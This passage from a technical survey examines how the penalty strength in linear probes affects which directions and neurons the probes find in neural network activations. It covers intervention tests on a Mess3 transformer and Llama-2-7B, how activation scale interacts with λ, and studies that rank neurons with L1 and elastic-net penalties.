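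In the mean-difference limit, every example in a class has equal influence on the probe's direction. The maximum-margin direction depends only on the few examples closest to the boundary, so one odd or mislabelled passage can noticeably change it.

Few probes reach the weak limit. On separable data, Mignacco and colleagues found that logistic regression had not reached it even at a λ of about $10^{-10}$. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that gradient descent on the unpenalised logistic loss also tends to the maximum-margin direction, but so slowly that the direction keeps changing long after the training error reaches zero. According to *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020), gradient descent converges to a direction if and only if the solution under a gradually weakening L2 constraint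 does, and the two directions are the same. The number of training steps therefore acts somewhat like a penalty strength, even in a probe with no penalty. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) excluded an unpenalised logistic probe for truth from its main evaluation because the analysis needed a direction that did not depend on such settings.

### Testing the directions by intervention

Emneby and colleagues compared ridge and unpenalised regression probes in two networks where they knew what a successful intervention should do.

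One was a small transformer that Shai and colleagues trained in 2024 on sequences from Mess3, a random process with three hidden states that emits one of three symbols at each step. The best predictor of the next symbol must track a belief, meaning the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. The three probabilities sum to one, so the possible beliefs form a triangle. Both the correct belief and the resulting prediction can be calculated exactly. The probes read the belief from the network's 64 final activations. Emneby and colleagues fitted them to all 9,840 sequences of one to eight symbols and weighted each sequence by its probability, which left no sampling noise.

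They intervened by making the smallest change to the activations that would move the probe's reading to a chosen belief. For a grid of 496 beliefs and three starting points, they then compared the network's next-symbol probabilities with those the chosen belief implies.

The other network was Llama-2-7B, with the birth-year probes introduced earlier. Each prompt consisted of a person's name and the words "was born in 19", and the probes read the activations at layer 8, at the last token of the name. Earlier work by Heinzerling and Inui had shown that some direction for such attributes does influence the model's answers, so a failed intervention would count against the probe. The intervention was the exchange described earlier, in which a base person's activation receives a source person's value along a unit direction $v$:

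$$\tilde h=h_{\text{base}}+(v\cdot h_{\text{source}}-v\cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v.$$

The next token is the decade digit. The expected decade is the average of the ten digits weighted by their probabilities, and the intervention loss is the mean squared difference between this and the source person's true decade.

For comparison, Emneby and colleagues used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), a method by Geiger and colleagues that does not optimize for decoding. It uses gradient descent to adjust a direction until exchanges along it have the intended effect on the output. For Mess3 it finds a plane, because beliefs in a triangle vary in two dimensions. For the ridge probes, Emneby and colleagues tried about a dozen values of λ and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss.

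| Network | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 transformer | Unpenalised | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
| Mess3 transformer | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Mess3 transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unpenalised | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
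| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The probe losses are measured on the data used for fitting, and the DAS probe loss comes from a readout fitted afterwards. In both networks the unpenalised probe has the lowest probe loss and by far the highest intervention loss. Its intervention loss of 13.7 on Llama is the same as with no intervention. Taking square roots of the intervention losses gives a typical error of 3.7 decades with no intervention, 2.7 with ridge and 2.5 with DAS. Ridge comes close to DAS, which is trained for intervention, but neither gives precise control. The DAS direction also predicts birth years poorly, explaining 31 per cent of their variance, compared with 75 per cent for the ridge probe.

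On Llama, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out names less well than the penalised probe. On Mess3, Emneby and colleagues found that it did better on held-out sequences, with a loss of 0.00043 against 0.0049 for the ridge probe, yet interventions with it still had almost no effect. Anyone choosing between these two Mess3 probes by held-out accuracy would therefore pick the one that barely steers the network.

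Chance covariance cannot explain the Mess3 result, since the main fit used every sequence. Low-variance components must have small but real covariances with the belief, which recur in new sequences even though the network does not use those components. Emneby and colleagues do not establish where these covariances come from. In the main fit, a single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ accounts for 91.5 per cent of the unpenalised probe's squared weight. By the ridge formula, even a penalty a million times weaker than the chosen one would have nearly eliminated the weight on that direction. This part of the result therefore supports using some penalty more strongly than it supports any particular λ.

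Noise matters more on Llama. Emneby and colleagues used half of the prompts to find the principal components and the other half to measure their covariances with birth year. Of the 4,096 components, 3,976 had a covariance within three standard errors of zero. The other 120 fell outside that range, compared with about 11 expected by chance. A small share of the components therefore carries information about birth years, but an unpenalised fit mixes it with noise from thousands of others.

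They also swapped values along one component at a time. The unpenalised probes had most of their weight on components where the swap hardly changed the output, while the ridge probes had most of theirs on components where it changed the output a lot. To test whether components with little individual effect could affect the output in combination, they ran DAS on Llama using only the 100 components with the largest unpenalised weights. It found no effective direction, but those components hold only 34.8 per cent of the probe's squared weight, so the search left most of that weight untested.

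As λ increased, probe loss rose steadily, while intervention loss fell and then rose again. On Llama, the ridge direction turned towards the DAS direction up to the selected λ and then away from it. Ridge's bias towards high-variance directions does not by itself explain its success, because the probe gives little weight to the largest principal component on Llama, whose variance of 25,570 is about 6,700 times the variance along the chosen ridge direction.

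Choosing λ by intervention loss and then reporting the same loss makes ridge look slightly better than it is. But the interventions only selected among a dozen probes, each fitted purely to decode, and this selection is very unlikely to have produced an angle of 26 degrees to DAS by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are usually within a degree or two of perpendicular. A more serious omission is that Emneby and colleagues do not report how well ridge steers when λ is chosen by validation accuracy, which is how Gao and colleagues choose it for logistic probes.

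The exchange is biased against directions along which activations vary little, because it moves the activations only as far as those of two people already differ. On Llama, that distance is typically more than 13 times greater along the ridge direction than along the unpenalised one. Moving the activations further along the unpenalised direction might have changed the answer, but it would have taken them outside their normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that such interventions can activate hidden circuits and give misleading confirmation.

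The evidence also comes from one language model and one property. The theory covers regression, whereas most probes are logistic. The proof shows how an unpenalised fit goes wrong, but not that ridge finds the direction the network uses. If activations varied little along that direction, a strong L2 penalty would suppress it too.

### Reading a property and changing it

For yes-or-no properties, most of the evidence comes from comparing the directions classifiers find with the difference between the two classes' mean activations. Even with unlimited data, the best direction for reading a property can differ from the direction in which activations shift when the property changes.

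A model with two neurons shows how. Let $y$ be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, equally common, and let $g$ be an unrelated feature with a normal distribution and variance 1. The activations are

$$h=y\,(1,0)+g\,(1,1)+\text{noise},$$

with a noise variance of 0.01 in each neuron. Truth moves the activations along (1, 0), which is also the direction of the mean difference. But $g$ disturbs the first neuron, and a probe can cancel it by subtracting the second. With an averaged loss, the ridge direction is $(1.01+\lambda,\,-1)$. Without a penalty it lies 45 degrees from the mean difference and classifies almost every statement correctly. The angle falls to 26 degrees at λ = 1 and 5 degrees at λ = 10. In the limit, the probe recovers the direction in which truth moves the activations, but its accuracy is only 84 per cent.

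*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) used a similar illustration to argue against taking directions from logistic regression. On real datasets of true and false statements, it found that mean-difference probes were about as accurate as logistic ones, but that the mean-difference directions had more influence on the models' outputs. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) borrows a distinction from neuroimaging, calling the probe's direction a filter and the mean difference a pattern. In its experiments on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds, results improved steadily as the direction moved from the filter towards the pattern.

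Theory also supports steering with the mean difference when nobody knows how the network reads a property. A blog post by the research group EleutherAI shows that if a linear readout with weights β predicts the label better than any constant guess, then $\beta\cdot\delta>0$, where δ is the mean activation for true statements minus the mean for false ones. Otherwise the readout's average score would be no higher for true statements than for false ones, and for the usual convex losses a constant would do at least as well. Adding a positive multiple of δ to the activations therefore always raises the readout's score.

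No other direction has this guarantee. In the two-neuron model, for example, a readout with weights proportional to (1, 2) beats a constant guess if suitably scaled, but a step along (1, −1) lowers its score. The guarantee covers the sign of the change but not its size, which could be very small, and it assumes the network reads the property linearly.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions ranging from a covariance-adjusted classifier to the mean difference, which are also the two ends of the ridge path in the two-neuron model. They steered three language models by adding each direction to the activations, and compared directions at the same level of side effects. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction in every model was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. For sentiment, an intermediate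 direction had a 27 to 56 per cent stronger effect than the mean difference itself, but this gain shrank or disappeared when the texts were matched. If ridge probes behave the same way, a λ chosen for accuracy will often be too small for steering.

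## Activation scale, penalty strength and comparisons between layers

The weights a probe needs depend on how large the activations are. If every activation becomes 10 times larger, weights a tenth of the size give the same scores. The L2 penalty on these smaller weights is 100 times lower and the L1 penalty is 10 times lower, while the number of nonzero weights stays the same. In general, if all activations grow by a factor $c$, writing $u=cw$ gives

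$$L(w\cdot ch)+\lambda\sum_j w_j^2=L(u\cdot h)+\frac{\lambda}{c^2}\sum_j u_j^2,$$

$$L(w\cdot ch)+\lambda\sum_j |w_j|=L(u\cdot h)+\frac{\lambda}{c}\sum_j |u_j|.$$

Multiplying the activations by c has the same effect as dividing λ by c² for ridge and by c for the lasso. It doesn't change which neurons an L0 limit selects.

### One λ for several layers

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so activations often grow with depth. A fixed L2 penalty then becomes effectively weaker from layer to layer, which can by itself produce a trend in accuracy. Suppose three layers hold the same information about true and false statements, encoded as in the earlier two-neuron model, but with activations scaled by 1, 3 and 10. With λ = 10 at every layer, ridge probes classify 86, 97 and almost 100 per cent of statements correctly. A plot of these accuracies would suggest that the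 network gradually computes whether a statement is true, but a weaker penalty would give nearly perfect accuracy at all three layers.

The differences can be much larger between a trained network and a copy with random weights, a common baseline for probes. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (Johny and Sankoorikal, 2026) reports that the output-layer activations of CBraMod, a network for brain recordings (EEG), had a standard deviation of 0.057 with trained weights and 7.32 with random ones. At that ratio, the same λ is about 16,000 times weaker for the random copy.

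Neurons within a layer can differ in scale too. In the four-neuron lasso example, the third neuron gets zero weight at λ = 0.35. If its activations were 10 times larger, its effective λ would be 0.035 and the lasso would give it a nonzero weight. A change of one standard deviation in this neuron would then move the score by 0.265, compared with 0.05 for the second neuron. But its weight would be 0.0265, so a ranking by weight would still place it below the second neuron.

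### Standardising each neuron

The usual remedy is to subtract each neuron's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Gao and colleagues calculate both from the training examples alone, so that no information leaks from the test set. After fitting, they divide each weight by its neuron's standard deviation $s_j$, which gives the weights $\omega_j$ for the original activations. In terms of these weights, the L2 penalty is proportional to

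$$\lambda\sum_j s_j^2\omega_j^2.$$

The factor $s_j^2$ removes the advantage of neurons with large activations, and rescaling a neuron no longer changes the probe's scores.

Standardising also removes some of the protection that ridge offers. In the earlier example of a loud and a quiet component, ridge kept the probe within 2 degrees of the loud one. If the two components were single neurons, standardising would give them equal variance, and ridge would shrink both weights by the same factor. After conversion back to the original activations, the probe would point 88 degrees away from the loud neuron, as it does with no penalty. Ridge still suppresses a quiet direction that is a combination of neurons, such as the difference between two neurons that nearly always agree, because that difference stays small after each neuron is standardised.

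The direction that the probe approaches under a very strong penalty also changes, from the difference between the class means to that difference with each coordinate divided by the neuron's variance. Researchers who want to keep the original limit can divide all of a layer's activations by one number, such as the average length of its activation vectors. This makes layers comparable in overall size, but the penalty still favors a few neurons with very large variance.

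Even with standardised activations, one λ can be too strong for one layer and too weak for another, because layers differ in how correlated their neurons are and how clearly they separate the classes. Gao and colleagues therefore choose λ separately for every layer.

### Examples per neuron

The best λ also depends on the number of examples $n$ relative to the number of neurons $p$. Gao and colleagues analyse this in a simplified model where the activations are independent normal variables and the probability of each label depends on the activations along one true direction. They split the fitted weight vector into a part of length α along the true direction and a perpendicular part of length σ, which is noise from the sample. As $n$ and $p$ grow in a fixed ratio, α and σ converge to values that depend only on $n/p$, λ and the strength of the signal.

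For a new example, the probe's score is α times the example's position along the true direction, plus independent noise of size σ. Accuracy is the probability that this score has the same sign as the label, averaged over examples. The penalty affects accuracy only through the ratio α/σ. When the ratio is zero, accuracy is at chance level, and as the ratio grows, accuracy approaches the best that any method could achieve.

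When the penalty is very strong and the labels follow the true direction without error, the weight vector is proportional to the average of each example's activations multiplied by its label. This average has a length of about 0.8 along the true direction, and the noise in the other $p-1$ directions has a total length of about $\sqrt{p/n}$, so α/σ is about $0.8\sqrt{n/p}$. With as many examples as neurons, the probe lies 51 degrees from the true direction and is right 71 per cent of the time. With 4 times as many examples, the angle is 32 degrees and the accuracy 82 per cent, and with 16 times as many, 17 degrees and 90 per cent.

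The same split gives a rough formula for stability. The cosine of the angle between two probes from separate samples is about $\alpha^2/(\alpha^2+\sigma^2)$, so a cosine of 0.90 would put each probe about 18 degrees from the true direction. This inference doesn't hold for the median of 0.90 that Gao and colleagues measured for tuned probes, because any two of their reduced datasets shared about four fifths of their examples and therefore much of their noise. Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the difference between class means was more stable on average than the tuned probe but 7.15 percentage points less accurate.

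Gao and colleagues tested the theory on real activations by varying the number of examples in each of 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. Predicted and measured accuracy had a median correlation of 0.90 at the best λ they tried. However, $p$ was constant within each combination, so the test can't separate the effect of $n/p$ from that of $n$ alone.

Their comparison of a fixed λ with a tuned one is more direct evidence that λ matters. The fixed λ was 1/n, or $C$ = 1, and the tuned λ was chosen from 100 values ranging from 100 times smaller to 10,000 times larger than that. The table averages accuracy over all layers of six language models.

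| Dataset | Fixed λ | Tuned λ | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 91.5% | 92.3% | 0.8 |
| Sarcasm | 86.6% | 88.5% | 1.9 |
| STSA (sentiment) | 88.5% | 90.6% | 2.1 |
| CounterFact | 70.6% | 75.4% | 4.8 |
| HateXplain | 68.2% | 73.7% | 5.5 |
| Common | 64.6% | 70.6% | 6.0 |

The overall gain thus comes mostly from the three datasets on which the probes are least accurate. On HateXplain, a dataset of hate speech, tuning λ reverses the ranking of Qwen models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Accuracy falls with model size from 68.7 to 67.7 to 66.3 per cent when λ is fixed, but rises from 70.9 to 73.0 to 74.0 per cent when it is tuned. Larger models have more neurons per layer, so the same dataset provides fewer examples per neuron, and the penalty at $C$ = 1 was probably too weak for them. A researcher who used only the fixed λ could have concluded that larger models represent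 hate speech less clearly.

### Unstated penalties

Logistic regression in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, applies an L2 penalty with $C = 1$ unless the user changes it, so many probes have a penalty that nobody chose. A study that reports only "logistic regression" may have used the same setting as Gao and colleagues' fixed probe.

Stopping training early also acts like a penalty. Suppose gradient descent starts from zero weights and minimises half the average squared error with step size η. After $t$ steps, the weight on a principal component of variance $v$ is a fraction $1-(1-\eta v)^t$ of its unpenalised value. With a ridge penalty λ, the fraction is $v/(v+\lambda)$, and the two are similar when λ is about $1/(\eta t)$. For example, 1,000 steps of size 0.01 correspond to a λ of about 0.1. A component with variance 0.001 then gets about 1 per cent of its unpenalised weight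 under either method.

The Adam optimiser divides each gradient by an estimate of its recent size, so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, even if the activations are small. Activations a tenth of the size need weights 10 times larger to produce the same output, so the probe needs about 10 times as many steps to reach them.

Johny and Sankoorikal found a case where this changed the conclusion. Dani and Liebe had reported that extra training on unlabelled recordings raised the score of BIOT, another EEG network, by 36 points in a test of seizure detection. But by default, their released code used pretrained weights for the baseline and started the extra training from random weights. BIOT's activations are 3.5 to 11 times larger with random weights than with pretrained ones, which favours the random network when training is short. The table gives scores for the two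 networks without any extra training, measured by ROC-AUC, the percentage of cases in which a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50.

| Probe | Pretrained BIOT | Random BIOT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for 10 epochs on raw activations | 55.0 | 90.1 |
| Trained for 10 epochs on standardised activations | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| Logistic regression | 84.0 | 89.1 |

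The random network's lead shrinks from 35 points to 5, even though neither network changes. The test recordings come from only two patients, so the remaining lead may not hold for others. On a second dataset, Siena, the extra training did start from pretrained weights. There, it appeared to add 9.2 points with raw activations but only 1.7 with standardised ones.

Weight decay is easily confused with an L2 penalty, but in AdamW, a variant of Adam, a decay of 0.01 is not the same as λ = 0.01. Each step shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting, so the effect depends on how long training lasts. With a learning rate of 0.0004 and a decay of 0.01, 10,000 steps of shrinkage remove only about 4 per cent of a weight. Because Adam's steps don't depend on the size of the activations, making the activations 10 times larger weakens the decay 10-fold, not 100-fold.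 If researchers put an L2 penalty in the loss instead, Adam does approach the ordinary ridge solution, provided they train for long enough.

Tuning helps only if the search covers the right range. Johny and Sankoorikal also fitted logistic probes with seven values of $C$ between 0.0001 and 100, and 45 of the 120 selected probes had a value at one end, not far above the 34 or so expected from random choice. However, 39 of those 45 had the strongest penalty tested, which suggests that an even stronger one might have suited some of them better. When they widened a separate search over AdamW settings from 16 to 30 combinations, the estimated effects of the extra training, which had ranged from −4.4 to +0.9 points, ranged from −1.1 to +5.7. They found no convincing gain in either case, but changing the search alone could evidently shift an estimate by several points.

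A wide range of λ can also contain only weak penalties. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used ridge probes to test whether robot-control models represent the object named in an instruction. They standardised the activations, had at most 60 combinations of scene and object, summed the loss over examples and searched for λ between 0.001 and 10. In a layer with 2,000 neurons, the squared standardised activations of $n$ examples add up to 2,000$n$, spread over at most $n$ principal components, so the average is at least 2,000 per component. A λ of 10 would shrink the weight on a component of that size by only 0.5 per cent. Even the strongest penalty in the search therefore has almost no effect, except on components with unusually low variance.

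### Layer profiles that survive a change of λ

Some findings barely depend on the penalty. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) probed TabPFNv2, a network that predicts missing labels in a table from the rows that have labels. The probes' average accuracy stayed near chance through most layers, then jumped from 0.47 at layer 8 to 0.78 at layer 9. They refitted the probes on 45 datasets with $C$ at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and the jump was between 0.291 and 0.321 for every value.

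Differences in activation scale are unlikely to explain this jump. At every layer, average accuracy with $C$ = 1 was within 0.012 of its value at 0.1 and at 10. Varying $C$ a hundredfold is equivalent to varying activation scale tenfold, so a moderate difference in scale between layers 8 and 9 could account for only a small part of the jump. The probes were probably also less sensitive to $C$ than they would be in a wider network or with fewer rows, since this network is only 192 neurons wide and most of the datasets have between 500 and 2,000 rows. An intervention also suggests that layer 9 is important, because the network's own accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49 when Biloš and colleagues made the attention between rows uniform at that layer.

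Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, found similar robustness in a vision network trained to recognise individual gorillas. Their probes for sex reached a ROC-AUC of 0.91 on gorillas absent from both the network's and the probes' training data. Changing the L2 penalty moved the ROC-AUC by only 0.008 on average in the second half of the network. The effect was visible only in the earliest layers, where the signal was weak and strong penalties made the probes underfit. A fixed strong penalty would therefore have exaggerated how much the probes improved with depth.

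This robustness holds only within the range of penalties they tried. The difference between class means, which is the strong-penalty limit for unstandardised activations, reached an AUROC of only 0.77 for sex. Nolting and colleagues also found that varying the penalty changed which training images contributed most to the probe's direction, so the probe can change even when its score is stable.

A layer profile should keep its shape when λ changes if the differences between layers are much larger than the effect of λ at any one layer. This is most likely when there are many independent examples per neuron, the activations are on a common scale, and the probes have trained to convergence. Independence matters because thousands of pictures of 46 gorillas provide less information about sex than pictures of thousands of gorillas.

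The broad shape of a profile is usually more reliable than the exact position of its peak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, tuning added 3.08 points at the best layer and 3.52 points on average, so much of the gain was common to strong and weak layers. But when two layers differ by a point or less, as the first two layers of the language model ELMo do in part-of-speech tagging, a different λ could easily reverse their order. Comparing such layers requires tuning λ separately for each one, over a range wide enough that accuracy falls at both ends.

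## L1 and elastic-net penalties and the choice of neurons

An L1 penalty sets many of a probe's weights to zero, leaving a short list of neurons with nonzero weights. Researchers have used such lists to find a neuron that detects sentiment and to estimate how many neurons a model needs to identify parts of speech. But the list depends on the penalty, and it can leave out neurons that encode the property and include neurons that don't.

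### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 neurons to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then fitted logistic probes to the network's activations. They followed a protocol that used an L2 penalty, but switched to an L1 penalty for text classification because L1 predicted better with very few labelled examples.

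Radford and colleagues took L1's advantage as a clue that only a few neurons mattered, because L1 needs fewer examples when most inputs are irrelevant. They looked at how much each neuron contributed to the probes and found one whose activations formed two clearly separated clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, a threshold on this neuron alone classified 92.30 per cent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a probe on all 4,096 neurons. When they fixed the neuron at a positive or negative value while the network was generating text, its reviews tended to have the matching sentiment, so the network does use the neuron.

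The L1 penalty only helped find the neuron. The main evidence comes from the threshold and the generated text, neither of which involves a penalty. Radford and colleagues also concluded that this neuron holds almost all the information about sentiment that the network retains, but the two accuracies don't establish that. They show that the other neurons add little to this one, which would also be true if fifty of them held slightly noisier copies of the same signal. A probe fitted to the other 4,095 neurons would have tested whether such copies existed.

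### Ranking neurons with an elastic net

Dalvi and colleagues devised a procedure for ranking neurons by their probe weights. They fitted elastic-net probes to recurrent translation models and language models to predict a tag for each word, such as its part of speech. Each probe has a separate set of weights for every tag. For each tag, the procedure sorts the neurons by absolute weight and takes them from the top until they account for a small percentage of the tag's total absolute weight. It pools the neurons selected for all the tags to start the ranked list. It then repeatedly raises the percentage and adds any newly selected neurons to the end of the list, until every neuron has a rank.

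Dalvi and colleagues checked the rankings in two ways. They set the activations of all but the top or bottom neurons to zero without changing the probe, and they also trained a new probe on the top or bottom neurons alone. The table gives the accuracies for English parts of speech in a translation model, where the probe with all neurons scored 93.5 per cent.

| Neurons kept | Others set to zero | Probe retrained |
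|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |
| Top 20% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5% | 87.2% |

The first test is close to circular. Neurons with small weights contribute little to the probe's scores, so a probe that has lost all its large weights is bound to do badly. Retraining reveals more about the representation. A probe retrained on the lowest-ranked fifth of the neurons still predicts 87.2 per cent of the tags correctly, so a low rank doesn't mean that a neuron has no information. Even the best of these figures should be compared with the 91.6 per cent scored by giving each word its most frequent tag, without using the network.

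The penalty strengths had little effect on accuracy. In the search over λ₁ and λ₂, the probe scored 94.01 per cent with no penalty and 93.40 per cent with the chosen value of 0.00001 for both. Accuracy was therefore almost no help in choosing between neuron rankings within this range. Dalvi and colleagues chose the values by hand, looking for a balance between single neurons and correlated groups.

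They also counted how many neurons made up a quarter of each tag's total weight. The end-of-sentence tag needed fewer than ten neurons, while nouns needed several dozen. These counts depend on the penalty. In the earlier four-neuron example, reaching 60 per cent of the total weight takes two neurons in the ridge probe but one in the lasso probe. Comparing tags within one probe is safer, but a rare tag contributes less to the loss, so the same λ₁ tends to leave it with fewer nonzero weights.

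Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, automated the choice of penalty. For each pair of strengths they calculated

$$S=\tfrac12\,(A_{\text{top}}-A_{\text{bottom}})-\tfrac12\,(A_0-A_\lambda).$$

$A_{\text{top}}$ and $A_{\text{bottom}}$ are the accuracies when only the top or bottom 20 per cent of neurons keep their activations. $A_0$ and $A_\lambda$ are the accuracies of the unpenalised and penalised probes. The first term favours penalties that concentrate the weights. If L1 leaves fewer than a fifth of the neurons with nonzero weights, keeping the top fifth reproduces the probe's output exactly, while keeping the bottom fifth leaves only the probe's constant terms. The search therefore tends to select probes that make a property look concentrated.

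Durrani and colleagues joined the activations of all of a model's layers into one vector and fitted a probe to it. They ranked the neurons, kept the top $N$ and retrained the probe, increasing $N$ in steps of 1 per cent until the accuracy came within half a point of the full probe's. The table gives their results for the language model BERT, which has 9,984 neurons across its layers.

| Task | Neurons kept | Accuracy with all | Accuracy with kept |
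|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 400 | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| Semantic tags | 400 | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Phrase boundaries (chunking) | 1,000 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Detailed syntactic tags (CCG) | 1,500 | 92.2% | 92.4% |

These counts are sounder than counts of large weights because retraining shows that the kept neurons are sufficient. But 400 is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest sufficient set, and many other sets of 400 might work as well. For the syntactic tags, the ranking had little effect when the researchers kept a fifth of the neurons without retraining. The probe scored 75.1 per cent with the top fifth and 71.1 with a random fifth. For parts of speech, the scores were 90.2 and 28.5.

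### Overlap between ridge and lasso rankings

Fan and colleagues tested whether different methods select the same neurons. They used the language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, each with 12 layers of 768 neurons. For each tag, they fitted binary probes to equal numbers of words with and without that tag, with λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.01. They then compared the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons from the lasso, ridge and elastic-net probes with those from three other methods. One of these, Probeless, ranks neurons by the difference between their mean activations in the two classes, without fitting a probe.

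The lasso and elastic-net lists overlapped with each other much more than the ridge lists did with those of any other method. Random lists overlapped by less than 3 per cent. Fan and colleagues suggest that ridge's top neurons may be correlated and hold redundant information, so they may not be the most predictive.

Their own accuracy figures suggest the opposite. They trained an unpenalised classifier on the top neurons from each method and averaged its accuracy over all parts of speech and all layers of BERT. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

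| Neurons | Ridge | Lasso | Probeless | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The ridge neurons predict best at every list size. Fan and colleagues discount this test because it favours methods that use a classifier, but that can't explain why ridge beats the lasso, since both use one. The results for random lists matter more. Thirty neurons picked at random reach 0.81 and 100 reach 0.92, so information about parts of speech is widespread enough that two good lists may share few neurons.

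The low overlap is also partly specific to BERT. At BERT's sixth layer, the average overlap with the other methods was 0.20 for ridge and 0.29 for the lasso, compared with 0.40 and 0.43 at the same layer of RoBERTa.

The strength of the ridge penalty offers another explanation. A very strong L2 penalty turns the probe towards the difference between class means, which for each neuron is its mean activation for words with the tag minus its mean for words without it. Ranking neurons by the size of their ridge weights then gives the same order as Probeless.

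The lasso starts from the same quantity. Suppose every weight is zero, so the probe gives every word the same probability $p$ of having the tag, equal to the share of words that have it. A small weight on neuron $j$, with the right sign, lowers the average logistic loss at a rate of $p(1-p)|\Delta_j|$ per unit of weight and raises the penalty at a rate of λ. All the weights therefore stay at zero as long as

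$$p(1-p)\,|\Delta_j|\le\lambda\quad\text{for every neuron } j.$$

As λ falls, the first neuron to get a nonzero weight is the one with the largest difference between class means. If the classes are of equal size and that difference is 0.8, the neuron enters the probe just below λ = 0.2. After that, the lasso and Probeless can rank neurons differently, because the lasso selects each further neuron for what it adds to those already in the probe. A near copy of the first neuron may rank second by difference in means but enter the lasso very late.

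Strong ridge and strong lasso penalties thus agree on the top neuron, and strong ridge gives the same full ranking as Probeless. Fan and colleagues' ridge lists were far from that limit, scoring only 0.27 for agreement with Probeless on a scale where 1 means identical lists. The lasso scored 0.45 and the elastic net 0.52. The low ridge score may therefore be due more to a weak penalty than to ridge selecting a different kind of neuron.

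When an elastic net uses the same value λ for λ₁ and λ₂, its L1 penalty is stronger than its L2 penalty for any weight with $|w_j| < 0.5$. This is because the L1 penalty pulls weights toward zero with constant strength λ, while the L2 penalty's pull is $2\lambda|w_j|$, which shrinks with the weight. The stronger L1 pull on small weights would help explain why the elastic net agrees with the lasso.

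This explanation is an inference, since Fan and colleagues used only one value of λ. Ridge's tendency to spread weight over similar neurons could also lower the overlap. Refitting the ridge probes with stronger penalties would show how much of the disagreement remains.

### Good rankings and good classifiers

Accuracy with the top-ranked neurons depends on the classifier as well as the ranking. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) separated the two effects by testing two classifiers with the same set of rankings. One classifier was the linear probe of Dalvi and colleagues. The other was a Gaussian classifier, which assumes that activations are normally distributed and ranks neurons by repeatedly adding the one that helps most. Antverg and Belinkov tested each one with the linear, Gaussian and Probeless rankings, the reverse of each,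 and a random order. The tests used a multilingual version of BERT and covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer.

In almost half the combinations, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the others, one classifier could do better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with the neurons its own ranking put first. Someone who compared the methods' accuracies, with each method using its own ranking, would have credited the more accurate one with finding better neurons.

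With few neurons, the linear classifier also did better using the Gaussian ranking than its own, probably because its own ranking comes from weights fitted with all the neurons available. Each weight reflects what a neuron adds to hundreds of others, which is a poor guide to how useful it would be in a set of ten.

Antverg and Belinkov then tested the rankings by intervening on the neurons, without a classifier. They shifted the top neurons from their average value for one grammatical form towards their average for another, and counted how often the model's predicted word kept its dictionary form but changed in the intended attribute. For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons produced this change in 37 per cent of predictions. Setting the same neurons to zero never did, so a test that only zeroes neurons could have suggested that the model does not use them.

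The Probeless ranking usually changed more predictions as intended than the linear one, and with fewer neurons. For Spanish number in the last layer, it changed 40 per cent of predictions as intended with 80 neurons, while the linear ranking changed 23 per cent with 150. But this comparison favours Probeless, because the intervention shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between its class means, and Probeless ranks neurons by that difference. It therefore selects the neurons that the intervention moves furthest. In XLM-R, the two rankings were about equally effective.

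### Neurons that cancel noise

As in the earlier model of true and false statements, a probe may use one neuron to cancel noise in another, so a large weight doesn't even show that a neuron is related to the property. Suppose $y$ is +1 for French passages and −1 for others, in equal numbers, and $n$ is an unrelated feature with mean 0 and variance 1. Two neurons have the activations

$$x_1=y+n,\qquad x_2=n.$$

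The best probe computes $x_1-x_2$, which equals $y$. It gives the neurons weights of 1 and −1, although the second neuron's activation is independent of the language. The first neuron alone explains only half of the variance in $y$, because $n$ accounts for half of that neuron's variance. If the second neuron's activations were half as large, its weight would be −2 and it would rank first.

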